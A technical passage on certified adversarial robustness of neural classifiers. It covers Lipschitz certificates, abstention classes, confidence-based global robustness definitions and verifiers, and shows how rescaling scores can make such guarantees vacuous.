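Certification software can also be vulnerable to rescaling even when the formula it implements is not. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the program that Leino and colleagues had released with their globally robust networks. They took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last. This leaves the true Lipschitz constants essentially unchanged, but the program computed far smaller ones and reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% for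 perturbations of up to 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, so the true figure was at most 13.2%.

The program had two more faults. Rounding made the computed Lipschitz constant zero when the weights were very small. The program also certified any input whose scores were all equal, at every perturbation size, even though such an input lies on a decision boundary.

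Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement that computes in exact arithmetic and proved its code correct. But deployed networks also round their calculations. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) constructed networks for which a certifier of this kind still issues false certificates on ordinary test images. He proposes adding a separate limit on how far rounding can move the scores.

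Anyone can test a claim of certified accuracy by attacking the network at the same perturbation size. If accuracy under attack is lower than the certified accuracy, the certificate is wrong.

### Dividing the output variation by the range of the scores

A simpler way to make output variation independent of scale might be to divide it by the score's range, its highest value minus its lowest over all inputs. The following calculation is an illustration using the running example, not a published definition. Each score runs from −4 to 4, a range of 8, and a perturbation of 0.1 can change it by 0.4, or 5% of the range. Dividing the scores by ten reduces the change to 0.04 and the range to 0.8, so the ratio is still 5%.

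The ratio passes the rescaling test, but it is a poor measure of robustness. Suppose the system accepts any input between −10 and 10, although every input in practice lies between −1 and 1. The scores $4x$ and $-4x$ now run from −40 to 40, so the ratio improves tenfold, to 0.5%. Yet a perturbation of 0.1 can still change the class of the same 10% of real inputs. For an image classifier, most possible inputs are noise, and extreme scores on a few of them could widen the range in the same way.

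The ratio also doesn't depend on where the boundary is. Adding 4 to class A's score moves the boundary from 0 to −0.5 and makes the classifier less accurate, but changes neither the variation nor the range of either score. The certified radius avoids both problems because it compares the sensitivity with the margin at the given input.

### A class for inputs that the network cannot certify

A certified radius belongs to one input. Leino and colleagues turned it into a definition of global robustness by adding an extra class, written $\bot$, which means "cannot certify". Their definition requires that

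$$\text{for all } x, y:\quad \|x-y\| \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class}(x) = \text{class}(y) \;\text{ or }\; \text{class}(x) = \bot \;\text{ or }\; \text{class}(y) = \bot.$$

Two nearby inputs cannot receive different ordinary classes, but either may receive the abstention label $\bot$. With abstention allowed, a classifier no longer has to be constant to be robust everywhere. Any path from class A to class B must cross a region where the network abstains, and that region is too wide to jump in one step of length $\delta$.

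To build such a network, one starts with an ordinary classifier and adds one score. Let $j$ be the predicted class, and let $K_i$ be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of score $z_i$. The extra score is

$$z_\bot = \max_{i \ne j}\,\bigl(z_i + (K_i + K_j)\,\delta\bigr).$$

A perturbation of size $\delta$ can raise the score of a rival class $i$ by at most $K_i\delta$ and lower the score of the predicted class $j$ by at most $K_j\delta$. The extra score is the largest value of $z_i + (K_i + K_j)\delta$ over all rivals. If $z_j$ is higher than the extra score, the network answers $j$, and no perturbation of size up to $\delta$ can change the original classifier's prediction. Otherwise the network abstains.

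Building the extra score with $\delta/2$ is enough to satisfy the global definition at distance $\delta$. If two inputs at most $\delta$ apart both receive an answer, the point halfway between them is within $\delta/2$ of each. The original classifier must therefore give that point the same class as each input, so the two answers are equal.

Dividing all the scores by $c$ also divides every $K_i$ by $c$, so the extra score shrinks in the same proportion as the others and the network abstains on exactly the same inputs. If the network instead abstained below a confidence threshold, dividing the scores could change which inputs it abstains on.

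Like rescaling, adding the same function to every score leaves decisions unchanged. Adding $100x$ to both scores in the running example gives $104x$ and $96x$, with the same margin and probabilities. But the separate Lipschitz constants now add up to 200 instead of 8, so a network built from these scores with $\delta = 0.2$ would abstain on every input. The formula with $\sqrt{2}L$ has the same weakness. Leino and colleagues give a tighter version that replaces $K_i + K_j$ with a bound on the Lipschitz constant of the difference $z_j - z_i$. That constant is still 8, so the added term has no effect.

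Such a network can be trained as usual, with the loss computed over all the scores, including the extra one. Because $\bot$ is never the right label, the loss penalizes every training example that the network misclassifies or cannot certify. Shrinking the scores does not change which one is highest, so it cannot turn an abstention into an answer.

### Coverage and certified accuracy

With $\delta = 0.2$ in the extra score, the example classifier answers when $8|x| > 8 \times 0.2$, or $|x| > 0.2$. Its coverage, the share of inputs it answers, is 80%. Dividing the scores by ten changes the condition to $0.8|x| > 0.8 \times 0.2$, so coverage is still 80%.

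The global definition at distance 0.2 requires an extra score of only 0.1, which raises coverage to 90%. A perturbation of up to 0.2 then cannot turn an answer of A into an answer of B, but it can turn an answer into an abstention wherever $|x|$ is between 0.1 and 0.3, which holds for a fifth of inputs. If a person has to handle every abstention, an attacker could use this to overload them.

A network that always abstains satisfies Leino and colleagues' definition, as they acknowledge, because the definition restricts only pairs of inputs that both receive an answer. Satisfying the definition is therefore not enough. The more useful measure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. A network that always abstains has a certified accuracy of zero.

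In the running example, certified accuracy at 0.2 is the average of sigmoid$(8|x|)$ over the inputs with $|x|$ above 0.2, counting all others as zero:

$$\int_{0.2}^{1} \frac{dx}{1+e^{-8x}} = \frac{\ln(1+e^{8}) - \ln(1+e^{1.6})}{8} \approx 0.777.$$

The classifier answers 80% of inputs, and its answer is both correct and certified on 77.7% of all inputs. Shrinking the scores does not change either percentage.

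A constant classifier can still score well on unbalanced data. If 95% of the patients in a screening test are healthy, a classifier that labels everyone healthy has a certified accuracy of 95% at every perturbation size. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that training for an extremely large radius makes constant functions the best solution. Reports of certified accuracy should therefore include the share of the most common class and, preferably, the certified accuracy for each class.

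The percentage comes from a finite test set, so it is only an estimate for new data. The Lipschitz bound, however, covers all inputs, so the network can compute a certified radius for each new input as it arrives.

### Certified accuracy from 2021 to 2026

Leino and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 58.4% on CIFAR-10 in 2021, for perturbations of up to 36/255 in $\ell_2$ distance. The best earlier method in their comparison that gives certain rather than probabilistic guarantees reached 51.3%. Their bound on the Lipschitz constant was loose, and they estimated that replacing it with the steepest slope they found would raise the 58.4% to about 64%.

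Randomized smoothing, a different kind of certificate, did better at 64.2%. It adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote among the resulting predictions. If the top two classes have vote probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, and $\sigma$ is the noise level, the certified radius is

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Each vote depends only on which class has the highest score, so this radius does not change under rescaling either. But the guarantee holds only with high probability, because one has to estimate the vote probabilities from samples. Certifying the CIFAR-10 test set took more than ten hours, compared with 0.4 seconds for the network of Leino and colleagues. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*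 (2026), smoothing and networks with limited Lipschitz constants remain the two leading approaches for $\ell_2$ perturbations.

Much of the later progress came from making the Lipschitz bound tighter. An orthogonal layer rotates or reflects its input without stretching or shrinking it in any direction, so each layer has a factor of 1 and multiplying these factors gives a fairly tight bound. Anil and colleagues showed that networks with limited layer norms cannot even represent the absolute value of a number if they use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, between layers. Sorting the values in small groups instead solves this, because sorting doesn't change the vector's length.

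Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced BRONet in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. BRONet computes orthogonal layers directly. Approximating them step by step had sometimes broken the guarantee in earlier designs. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) adjusted the layers during training while keeping their matrices orthogonal. This takes little enough computation that they could train networks with up to two billion parameters.

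The table gives certified accuracy in percent for perturbations of up to 36/255, with ordinary accuracy in brackets. "Extra images" means additional training images produced by an image generator.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leino and colleagues | 58.4 (77.0) | – | 22.4 (35.5) | – |
| BRONet | 70.6 (81.6) | 40.2 (54.3) | 29.0 (41.2) | 37.6 (49.3) |
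| BRONet, extra images | 78.3 (87.2) | 49.1 (61.6) | – | 40.7 (52.3) |
| LipNeXt | 73.2 (85.0) | 44.1 (57.4) | 35.0 (45.5) | 41.2 (57.0) |
| LipNeXt, extra images | 81.7 (92.7) | 55.2 (63.6) | – | – |

On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt's ordinary accuracy is 92.7%, close to the 93.0% of the ordinary network in the *LiST* experiments. A tight limit on sensitivity therefore no longer has to reduce accuracy much on this dataset, given a very large network and enough training images. Without the extra images, further enlarging LipNeXt raised its ordinary accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy.

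On ImageNet, BRONet with extra images comes within half a point of Hu and colleagues' model, using 86 million parameters instead of two billion. The 3-point improvement that Hu and colleagues report is over BRONet without extra images.

The perturbations are also very small. A change of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 photo, shifts each value by about two-thirds of one brightness level out of 255. On ImageNet, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 22.4% for perturbations of up to 1.

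The ranking can also depend on the perturbation size. On CIFAR-10, an older network called AOL has a certified accuracy of only 64.0% at 36/255. At 108/255, however, it has 49.0%, while LipNeXt without extra images reaches at most 45.9%. A user should decide which perturbation sizes matter before comparing networks.

### Allowing similar classes to touch

Abstaining near the boundary between every pair of classes can be wasteful. If a photo shows both a road and a pasture, either label may be acceptable, so separating the two classes has little benefit. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) therefore lets the network answer with a set of classes. Its relaxed top-$K$ robustness requires that, for at least one $k$ from 1 to $K$, no perturbation of up to $\delta$ changes which classes have the $k$ highest scores.

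Fixing $k$ in advance would not relax the original requirement, because a prediction can be robust for $k = 1$ but not for $k = 2$. With scores of 5, 1 and 0.9, for example, a small perturbation cannot change the top class but may change which class comes second. A related version, affinity robustness, accepts only sets of classes that fit within a group chosen beforehand, such as one of similar animals.

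Both versions compare differences between scores with Lipschitz bounds, so rescaling still cancels out, and on suitable data they led to fewer abstentions. However, a large $K$ again lets networks pass vacuously. If $K$ equals the number of classes, the set always contains every class, so it never changes and every network passes. Certified accuracy of this kind therefore means little unless the sizes of the sets are also reported.

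### What certified accuracy leaves out

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is right. Brau and colleagues point out that a model that is confidently wrong at a certified input stays confidently wrong throughout the surrounding region. In the running example with $\delta = 0.2$, the certified answer for an input just beyond 0.2 is wrong about one time in six.

A user who needs answers that are right at least 90% of the time would have to use the stated probabilities to screen out such inputs, and certified accuracy does not measure whether those probabilities are reliable. Dividing the example's scores by ten leaves certified accuracy at 77.7%, but no answer then reaches a confidence of 0.9, so this user would reject them all.

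## Defining robustness only for confident predictions

A user who acts only on predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 may not mind if the others are fragile, so a definition of robustness can apply to confident predictions alone. This also avoids the conflict that made the obvious global definition useless. The top two scores are equal at a decision boundary, so the confidence there is at most 0.5. A requirement with a threshold above 0.5 does not apply at the boundary, and a classifier can meet it while predicting more than one class.

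However, rescaling the scores changes the confidence, so a developer can shrink them to exempt inputs from such a definition without making those inputs any harder to attack.

### Origin in computer security

The idea comes from Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*. They trained classifiers to detect spam accounts and spam links on Twitter, and websites that hijack visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. An attacker can change some features of a spam account, such as the number of tweets it sends, almost for free. Changing other features, such as the number of followers, costs money because accounts with more followers sell for higher prices.

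The low-cost features still help to catch attackers who have not adapted, so discarding them would reduce accuracy. Chen and colleagues let these features tip the balance in doubtful cases but not overturn a confident detection. Their classifier has a single score $F(x)$, answers "malicious" when $F(x) \ge 0$, and has a confidence of sigmoid$(F(x))$ that the input is malicious. For all inputs $x$ and $x'$ that differ only in low-cost features, they require that

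$$\text{sigmoid}(F(x)) \ge 0.98 \;\Rightarrow\; F(x') \ge 0.$$

The requirement does not limit the size of the change, because an attacker can set a low-cost feature to any value. It also applies in only one direction, since attackers want malicious inputs to look harmless, not the reverse.

To train such a classifier, Chen and colleagues repeatedly search for a pair of inputs that violates the requirement and adjust the classifier to remove the violation. The adjustment enforces a stronger condition:

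$$F(x) - F(x') \le \ln\frac{0.98}{0.02} \approx 3.89$$

A score of at least 3.89, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.98, then cannot fall below zero. This condition limits how far the output can vary in one direction, so dividing the scores by a large enough number satisfies it without changing any decision.

Meeting the requirement reduced accuracy only slightly. On spam accounts, an ordinary tree-based classifier caught 87.0% of spammers and wrongly flagged 2.3% of legitimate users, but it violated the requirement. The classifier of Chen and colleagues caught 86.1% and wrongly flagged 2.6%, and it provably met the requirement for attackers who change any one low-cost feature. One ordinary detector of mining websites met the requirement without special training because it did not use the only low-cost feature.

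These detection rates count every account with a score of at least 0, but the guarantee covers only detections with a confidence of at least 0.98. Shrinking the scores would leave both rates unchanged, even if no detection then reached 0.98. A buyer of such a detector should therefore ask what share of spammers it detects with at least that confidence.

### Three definitions for neural networks

In 2024, Athavale and colleagues adapted the idea to neural networks and small perturbations. For a confidence threshold $\kappa$, they require that

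$$\text{for all } x, y:\quad \|x-y\| \le \delta \;\text{ and }\; \text{conf}(x) > \kappa \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class}(x) = \text{class}(y).$$

This definition is one-sided because the network's confidence has to exceed the threshold on only one of the two inputs. No perturbation may change a confident prediction, even if the network has little confidence in the new class.

A fixed threshold gives only a pass or a fail. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, look instead for the smallest threshold that works, and they set it on the margin $m(x)$, which they call the class confidence. For each class, they seek the smallest $t$ such that

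$$\text{for all } x \text{ in the class and all permitted perturbed versions } x':\quad m(x) \ge t \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class}(x') = \text{class}(x).$$

A developer can use the result to identify which predictions are safe from a given perturbation and to compare perturbations, such as rotating an image, brightening it or blacking out a square.

The third definition dates from 2026, when Athavale and colleagues argued that their one-sided version is often too strict. Suppose a classifier labels a photo "dog" with 95% confidence and an attack changes the label to "cat" with 60% confidence. If the system sends every prediction below 80% to a person, nobody acts on the wrong label. The two-sided definition therefore counts a violation only when both predictions are confident:

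$$\|x-y\| \le \delta,\;\; \text{conf}(x) > \kappa \;\text{ and }\; \text{conf}(y) > \kappa \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class}(x) = \text{class}(y).$$

A network that satisfies the one-sided definition at some threshold also satisfies the two-sided definition at that threshold and all higher thresholds, but the converse does not hold. In the running example, a confidence above 0.75 requires $|x|$ to be above 0.137, so confident inputs from opposite classes are more than 0.27 apart. The classifier therefore satisfies the two-sided definition for perturbations of up to 0.2. But it violates the one-sided definition, because a perturbation of 0.2 can move an input from 0.15, where its confidence is 0.77, to −0.05, where the predicted class is different.

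The choice between the one-sided and two-sided definitions depends on what the system does with low-confidence predictions. A spam filter usually delivers whatever it does not classify as spam, so an attacker succeeds even if the filter has only 51% confidence that the message is harmless. Such a system needs the one-sided definition. The two-sided definition is enough only if the system withholds every prediction below the threshold, in which case it works like the abstention class of Leino and colleagues.

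Under both definitions, an attacker can still lower the confidence without changing the class. In the running example, moving an input from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers the confidence from 0.92 to 0.69, so a system that sends cases with confidence below 0.75 to a person would now send this one.

### How smaller scores turn a fail into a pass

The table shows the results of the rescaling test on the running example, with perturbations of up to 0.2 and a confidence threshold of 0.75. With two classes, that threshold corresponds to a margin of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10.

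| Scores divided by | Confidence exceeds 0.75 when | Share of inputs above the threshold | One-sided definition | Smallest working margin threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\lvert x\rvert > 0.137$ | 86% | fails | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | $\lvert x\rvert > 0.206$ | 79% | passes | 1.07 |
| 5 | $\lvert x\rvert > 0.687$ | 31% | passes | 0.32 |
| 10 | never | 0% | passes vacuously | 0.16 |

All four classifiers make the same decisions, and in each, a perturbation of 0.2 can change the class of the same 20% of inputs. Dividing the scores by 1.5 is enough to turn the fail into a pass, because every input whose confidence still exceeds the threshold is more than 0.2 from the boundary. After division by 10, the highest confidence is 0.69, so no input meets the definition's condition and the classifier passes vacuously.

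Dividing the scores by $c$ has the same effect as keeping them and multiplying the threshold's margin by $c$. The classifier with scores divided by 1.5 therefore passes at a confidence of 0.75 for the same reason that the original passes at 0.84. Both results describe the same inputs and boundary, but the first sounds like a stronger guarantee. Reporting the share of inputs above the threshold, which is 79% in both cases, would make the equivalence obvious. Requiring a minimum share would rule out vacuous passes.

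The two-sided definition has the same weakness. With perturbations of up to 0.3, the original classifier fails it because the inputs 0.15 and −0.15 belong to different classes and both have a confidence of 0.77. After its scores are divided by 1.5, confident inputs from opposite classes are at least 0.41 apart, so it passes.

The same loophole exists for any number of classes. Let $R$ be the largest gap between the highest and lowest scores at any input. After division by $c$, the confidence of a network with $K$ classes is at most

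$$\frac{1}{1 + (K-1)e^{-R/c}},$$

which approaches $1/K$ as $c$ grows. Any network with bounded scores can therefore pass both definitions vacuously at any threshold above $1/K$. With ten classes and a threshold of 0.75, it is enough to divide the scores by $R/3.29$.

Training can have a similar effect even if nobody deliberately rescales the scores. The *LiST* network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 has an average confidence of about 0.4 on ten classes, so fewer than half of its predictions can have confidence above 0.75.

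### Why the smallest working margin cannot rank networks

In the last column of the table, the smallest margin threshold that works falls from 1.6 to 0.16, in proportion to the scores. This drop only reflects the smaller scores, so it is not an improvement, although a lower threshold would normally leave fewer predictions without protection.

Such a comparison could be misleading for the networks that Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested on handwritten digits. The highest margin that any input can reach, averaged over classes, is 3.3 for a small adversarially trained network and 147 for a larger ordinary one. When each pixel can change by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest working thresholds are about 1.9 and 37, so the small network looks about 19 times better. But the larger network looks better when each threshold is taken as a share of the highest possible margin, which is 58%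 for the small network and 25% for the larger one.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen report their thresholds as percentages of the highest margin, which rescaling the scores does not affect. In the running example, the threshold is 20% of the highest margin both before and after dividing the scores. But like output variation divided by the range of the scores, the percentage improves when the system accepts more extreme inputs, even if those never occur in practice.

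Comparisons within one network are safer, because all its thresholds share a scale. For one digit classifier, blacking out a particular five-by-five square cannot turn a 5 into a 4 if the margin is above 2, but ruling out a change to 0 requires a margin above 13. So under this perturbation, the classifier confuses 5 with 0 more easily than with 4, whatever the scale of the scores.

### Proofs that pair two copies of a network

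As with other global definitions, a verifier has to analyze two copies of the network together, but for the confidence-based versions it must also handle the softmax function. Athavale and colleagues (2024) used the verifier Marabou, which accepts only functions made of straight pieces. They therefore estimated the confidence from the margin alone and replaced the curved sigmoid function with 35 straight segments.

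With $K$ classes, ignoring the scores below the top two can misstate the confidence by up to

$$\frac{K-2}{(\sqrt{K-1}+1)^2}.$$

This error is 0.17 for three classes and 0.5 for ten, so the method works only for networks with few classes. It affected a three-class model of reoffending risk trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. Athavale and colleagues tested the model against a fairness version of the definition, which forbids a change of class between people who differ mainly in a sensitive attribute. They proved that ethnicity could not change a prediction with a confidence above 0.999, and found a case in which it changed one with a confidence of 0.969. The method could not settle the range in between.

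A search for a threshold at which the network passes will always succeed eventually, because softmax confidence never quite reaches 1 and every network therefore passes at a threshold of 1. A proof at 0.999 is informative only if the model often makes predictions with that much confidence.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's verifier, VHAGaR, looks for the highest margin at which a perturbation can still change the class. The smallest threshold that works is just above that margin. An attack first finds good examples to start from. VHAGaR then raises a lower limit when it finds a violation with a larger margin and reduces an upper limit when it rules violations out. It saves time by linking the two copies of the network wherever the perturbation allows. For example, if the perturbation blackens one pixel, every neuron that does not depend on that pixel has the same value in both copies.

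With three hours per problem, the average gap between VHAGaR's two limits was 1.9. When Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen used Marabou for the same task, the average gap was 154.7. Both averages are apparently in units of the scores, so networks with large scores affect them most, and dividing every network's scores by ten would divide both averages by ten. The ratio between the averages, about 80, would not change, so it is better evidence of VHAGaR's advantage than either average alone.

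TwoSafe, the verifier that let Athavale and colleagues move from 15 neurons to layers of 500 in 2026, describes each pair of inputs by a shared part and two small separate parts. For an input coordinate between 0 and 1 and a perturbation of up to 0.1, the two inputs are

$$x = 0.5 + 0.45\,e_1 + 0.05\,e_2, \qquad y = 0.5 + 0.45\,e_1 + 0.05\,e_3,$$

where $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ can each take any value from −1 to 1. The shared term $e_1$ moves both inputs through the whole range, while the other two terms keep them within 0.1 of each other. TwoSafe carries this description through the network layer by layer, together with a separate limit on the difference between the copies. If it cannot decide a case, it splits the ranges in half and tries again.

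The table gives the lowest threshold at which TwoSafe proved each definition within two hours. The particle classifier is a network for experiments at CERN, and the activity classifier uses smartphone sensors to recognize movements such as walking.

| Network | Neurons | Perturbation | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam results | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Particle classifier | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
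| ACAS Xu | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Activity classifier | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Activity classifier | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

The activity classifier's inputs run from −1 to 1, so a perturbation of 0.01 is 1/200 of the range. At that size and a threshold of 0.9, TwoSafe proved in 11 seconds that the network satisfies the two-sided definition, but could not determine within two hours whether it satisfies the one-sided definition. The network may still satisfy the one-sided definition, because a timeout is not evidence of a violation.

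Higher thresholds usually make proofs easier. The one-sided proof for ACAS Xu took 6,742 seconds at a threshold of 0.7 but only 182 at 0.99. Athavale and colleagues explain that a higher threshold leaves less of the input space to check. Shrinking the scores does the same, so a quick proof can be a sign that the guarantee covers very little.

### How many real inputs exceed the threshold

In their main results, none of the four papers reports the share of real inputs above its threshold, although this share determines how useful the guarantee is. Some of their other figures suggest that the share can be very small, or even zero.

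Athavale and colleagues' German Credit model classifies loan applicants as good or bad risks. They found violations of the one-sided definition at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved that the model satisfies it above 0.75 "for all input distances". Taken literally, this means that the model passes vacuously, because no input can have a confidence above 0.75. If the permitted distance covers the whole input space, the definition would require every other input to be in the same class as that one, but the violations at lower thresholds show that the model uses both classes. They tested distances of up to 1.0, which would cover the whole space if every feature ran from 0 to 1.

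They acknowledge that networks with low confidence can pass vacuously, but they treat this as a separate problem of calibration. An accurate network with low confidence is badly calibrated, but good calibration does not rule out vacuous passes. The German Credit model is only 71% accurate, so it could be well calibrated and still never reach a confidence of 0.75.

Their result for Adult, a dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, raises a different doubt. They report that their two-class model is safe for confidence values above 0.5. Two-class confidence is never below 0.5, so a threshold of exactly 0.5 exempts only ties, and the definition becomes almost the same as the original, which only constant classifiers satisfy. If the proof holds at 0.5, small changes to continuous features such as age essentially never change the model's answer. The model's accuracy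 of 77% is consistent with this, because about three quarters of the people in the dataset belong to the lower income group, and a classifier that gave everyone that label would do almost as well.

TwoSafe includes a basic check for vacuous passes, which looks for at least one input above the threshold. It found one for every network in the table except ACAS Xu, so the ACAS Xu guarantees may be vacuous. Finding one such input shows that a pass is not vacuous, but it doesn't show that the guarantee covers any inputs the system will receive in practice.

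Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen report more useful information because they compare each threshold with the highest margin among the dataset's images. The threshold was 0.9 times that margin on average and reached 3.1 times that margin in some cases. For the small adversarially trained digit classifier, with pixel changes of up to 0.1, the threshold was 81% of the highest possible margin, but the dataset's images reached only 73%. Both percentages are averages over classes, so for at least some classes the guarantee protects none of the dataset's images.

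The thresholds are so high partly because the definition covers every possible image, including meaningless noise. When each pixel could change by up to 0.05, the same classifier needed a threshold of 58%, but a search over 70,000 images from the dataset found changes of class only at margins of up to 26%. A threshold between these values might be high enough to cover all realistic images, but nobody has a formal description of realistic images that a verifier could use. The guarantee covers more images when the perturbation is milder. Blacking out a small square in the corner, where digits rarely appear, required a threshold of only 2% for the larger network, and the margins of dataset images on that network reached 42%.

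### Whether confidence falls near a decision boundary

These definitions are useful only if a network's confidence is low wherever a small perturbation can change the class. Confidence must fall to 0.5 or below at the decision boundary, but it can rise steeply on either side, as it did in the ordinary network that Brau and colleagues plotted. Such a network would pass only if the confidence threshold were very high or its scores were shrunk.

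How well does the margin predict the distance to the boundary in practice? This is the subject of work by Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*. They call a network margin-consistent if a larger margin always means a larger distance. For any two inputs,

$$d(x_1) \le d(x_2) \;\Leftrightarrow\; m(x_1) \le m(x_2),$$

where $d(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest input with a different class. They prove that this holds exactly when, for every perturbation size, some margin threshold perfectly separates the inputs that a perturbation can flip from those it cannot. This is more than Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen require, because their threshold can leave robust inputs below it.

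Dividing the scores by a constant does not change the order of the margins, so margin consistency passes the rescaling test. But it does not measure how robust a network is. The running example is perfectly margin-consistent because its margin is always eight times the distance to the boundary, but so is a similar classifier whose inputs all lie within 0.01 of the boundary.

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They estimated each image's distance with an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, then compared the ranking of images by distance with the ranking by margin. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of image pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the networks. A value of 0.75 means that about seven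 pairs in eight are in the same order.

The other two networks had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.43, although the one with 0.43 withstood attacks on 64% of images, more than most of the other networks. High accuracy under attack therefore doesn't guarantee that the margin identifies the fragile predictions.

Even the better networks would violate a strict definition at any useful threshold. Ngnawé and colleagues set a margin threshold that flagged 95% of the images for which a perturbation of 8/255 per pixel could change the prediction. For the 30 networks, this threshold also flagged between 12% and 33% of the robust images. The 5% of fragile images it missed had margins above the threshold, so each one violates the margin-based definition. The correlation can help a system decide which cases to examine more closely, but it cannot support a claim about all inputs.

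All of these networks had also been trained to resist attacks, and the images came from the same source as their training data. Ngnawé and colleagues leave other kinds of data and deliberately constructed inputs for future work, but a global definition has to cover both. They did find small margins on the adversarial examples they generated to estimate distances. This is expected, because an attack designed to find the smallest successful change stops just beyond the boundary. A different attack could continue into a region of high confidence.

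For the two weak networks, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network to predict the distance from the values that enter the last layer. This raised the correlations from 0.28 to 0.57 and from 0.43 to 0.62. Dividing the last layer's weights by a constant would not affect these predictions, so a threshold on the predicted distance would be harder to manipulate than one on confidence. But the predictions are estimates, with no guarantee that any given one is right.

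### Ignoring low-confidence errors around a single input

The same idea also exists for local robustness, where one input is fixed and a verifier needs only one copy of the network. Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, define a relaxed version that ignores wrong answers with low confidence. For a given input $x_0$, they require that

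$$\text{for all } x:\quad \|x-x_0\| \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class}(x) = \text{class}(x_0) \;\text{ or }\; \text{conf}(x) < \kappa.$$

The threshold here applies to the perturbed input, not the original. In one example from Afzal and colleagues, a network labels a photo "horse" with 86% confidence. Changing each pixel by up to 16/255 can change the label to "deer", but with only 24% confidence. An ordinary verifier would report that the network is not robust at this photo. Afzal and colleagues prove that every wrong label within that distance has a confidence below 80%, so the network satisfies the relaxed definition at an 80% threshold.

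This is a sensible result for a system that rejects predictions with confidence below 0.8, but shrinking the scores can also produce it. In the running example, a perturbation of 0.3 can move an input from 0.1 to −0.2, where the classifier gives the wrong class a confidence of 0.83. Halving the scores lowers that confidence to 0.69, so the classifier passes at a threshold of 0.8.

Afzal and colleagues add the condition to the network as a few extra layers, so they can use existing verifiers unmodified. They ran 8,870 tests on networks with up to 138 million parameters, far larger than any network in the global proofs. Like the other methods, theirs replaces the confidence with the margin. For a threshold of 80%, it excuses a wrong answer only if its margin is below $\ln 4$, or 1.39. With ten classes, an answer with that margin can have a confidence as low as 31%, so the verifier can reject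 a network over errors that the definition would excuse.

They also describe a strong version, which sets a minimum for the confidence in the original class under perturbation. With a minimum of 30%, a network fails on a photo of a ship if a perturbation reduces its confidence from 96% to 22%, even if the label is still "ship". This version rules out the attack that the one-sided and two-sided definitions allow, in which the attacker makes a confident case doubtful so that a person has to review it.

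Shrinking the scores cannot help a classifier pass the strong version, because it lowers the confidence of every prediction. In the running example, at $x = 0.5$ with perturbations of up to 0.2, the lowest confidence is 0.92. The classifier passes if the required minimum is 0.75, but dividing its scores by ten reduces the lowest confidence to 0.56 and it fails. Enlarging the scores can help. With perturbations of up to 0.4, the original classifier fails because its lowest confidence is 0.69, but doubling its scores raises this to 0.83 and it passes. An overconfident classifier therefore has an advantage under this version, as an underconfident one does under the others.

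## Requiring that confident predictions be frequent and calibrated

Shrinking the scores helps a classifier meet a confidence-based definition of robustness because fewer of its predictions then reach the confidence threshold. A tester can respond by requiring enough predictions to reach the threshold, deriving the threshold from the classifier's own confidence values, or restoring the scale of the scores before the test.

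### A minimum share of confident predictions

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, relax the one-sided definition so that it covers inputs drawn at random from a data distribution instead of all inputs. Let $d(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest input with a different class. An input is a counterexample if its confidence is at least $\kappa$ and yet $d(x) < \delta$. The simplest relaxation would require counterexamples to be rare:

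$$\Pr\bigl(d(X) < \delta \;\text{ and }\; \text{conf}(X) \ge \kappa\bigr) < \varepsilon$$

In the running example, with perturbations of up to 0.2 and a threshold of 0.75, the counterexamples are the inputs with $|x|$ between 0.137 and 0.2, which make up 6.3% of the total. Dividing the scores by ten reduces this to zero, because no input then reaches the threshold. Blohm and colleagues point out that this joint probability is trivially zero whenever $\kappa$ is high enough, so they use a conditional probability:

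$$\Pr\bigl(d(X) < \delta \;\big|\; \text{conf}(X) \ge \kappa\bigr) < \varepsilon$$

For the original classifier, this ratio is 6.3% divided by 86.3%, or 7.3%. For the classifier with scores divided by ten, it is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Blohm and colleagues therefore give a guarantee only when at least a share $p_{\min}$ of inputs reach the threshold.

### How a sample can support the guarantee

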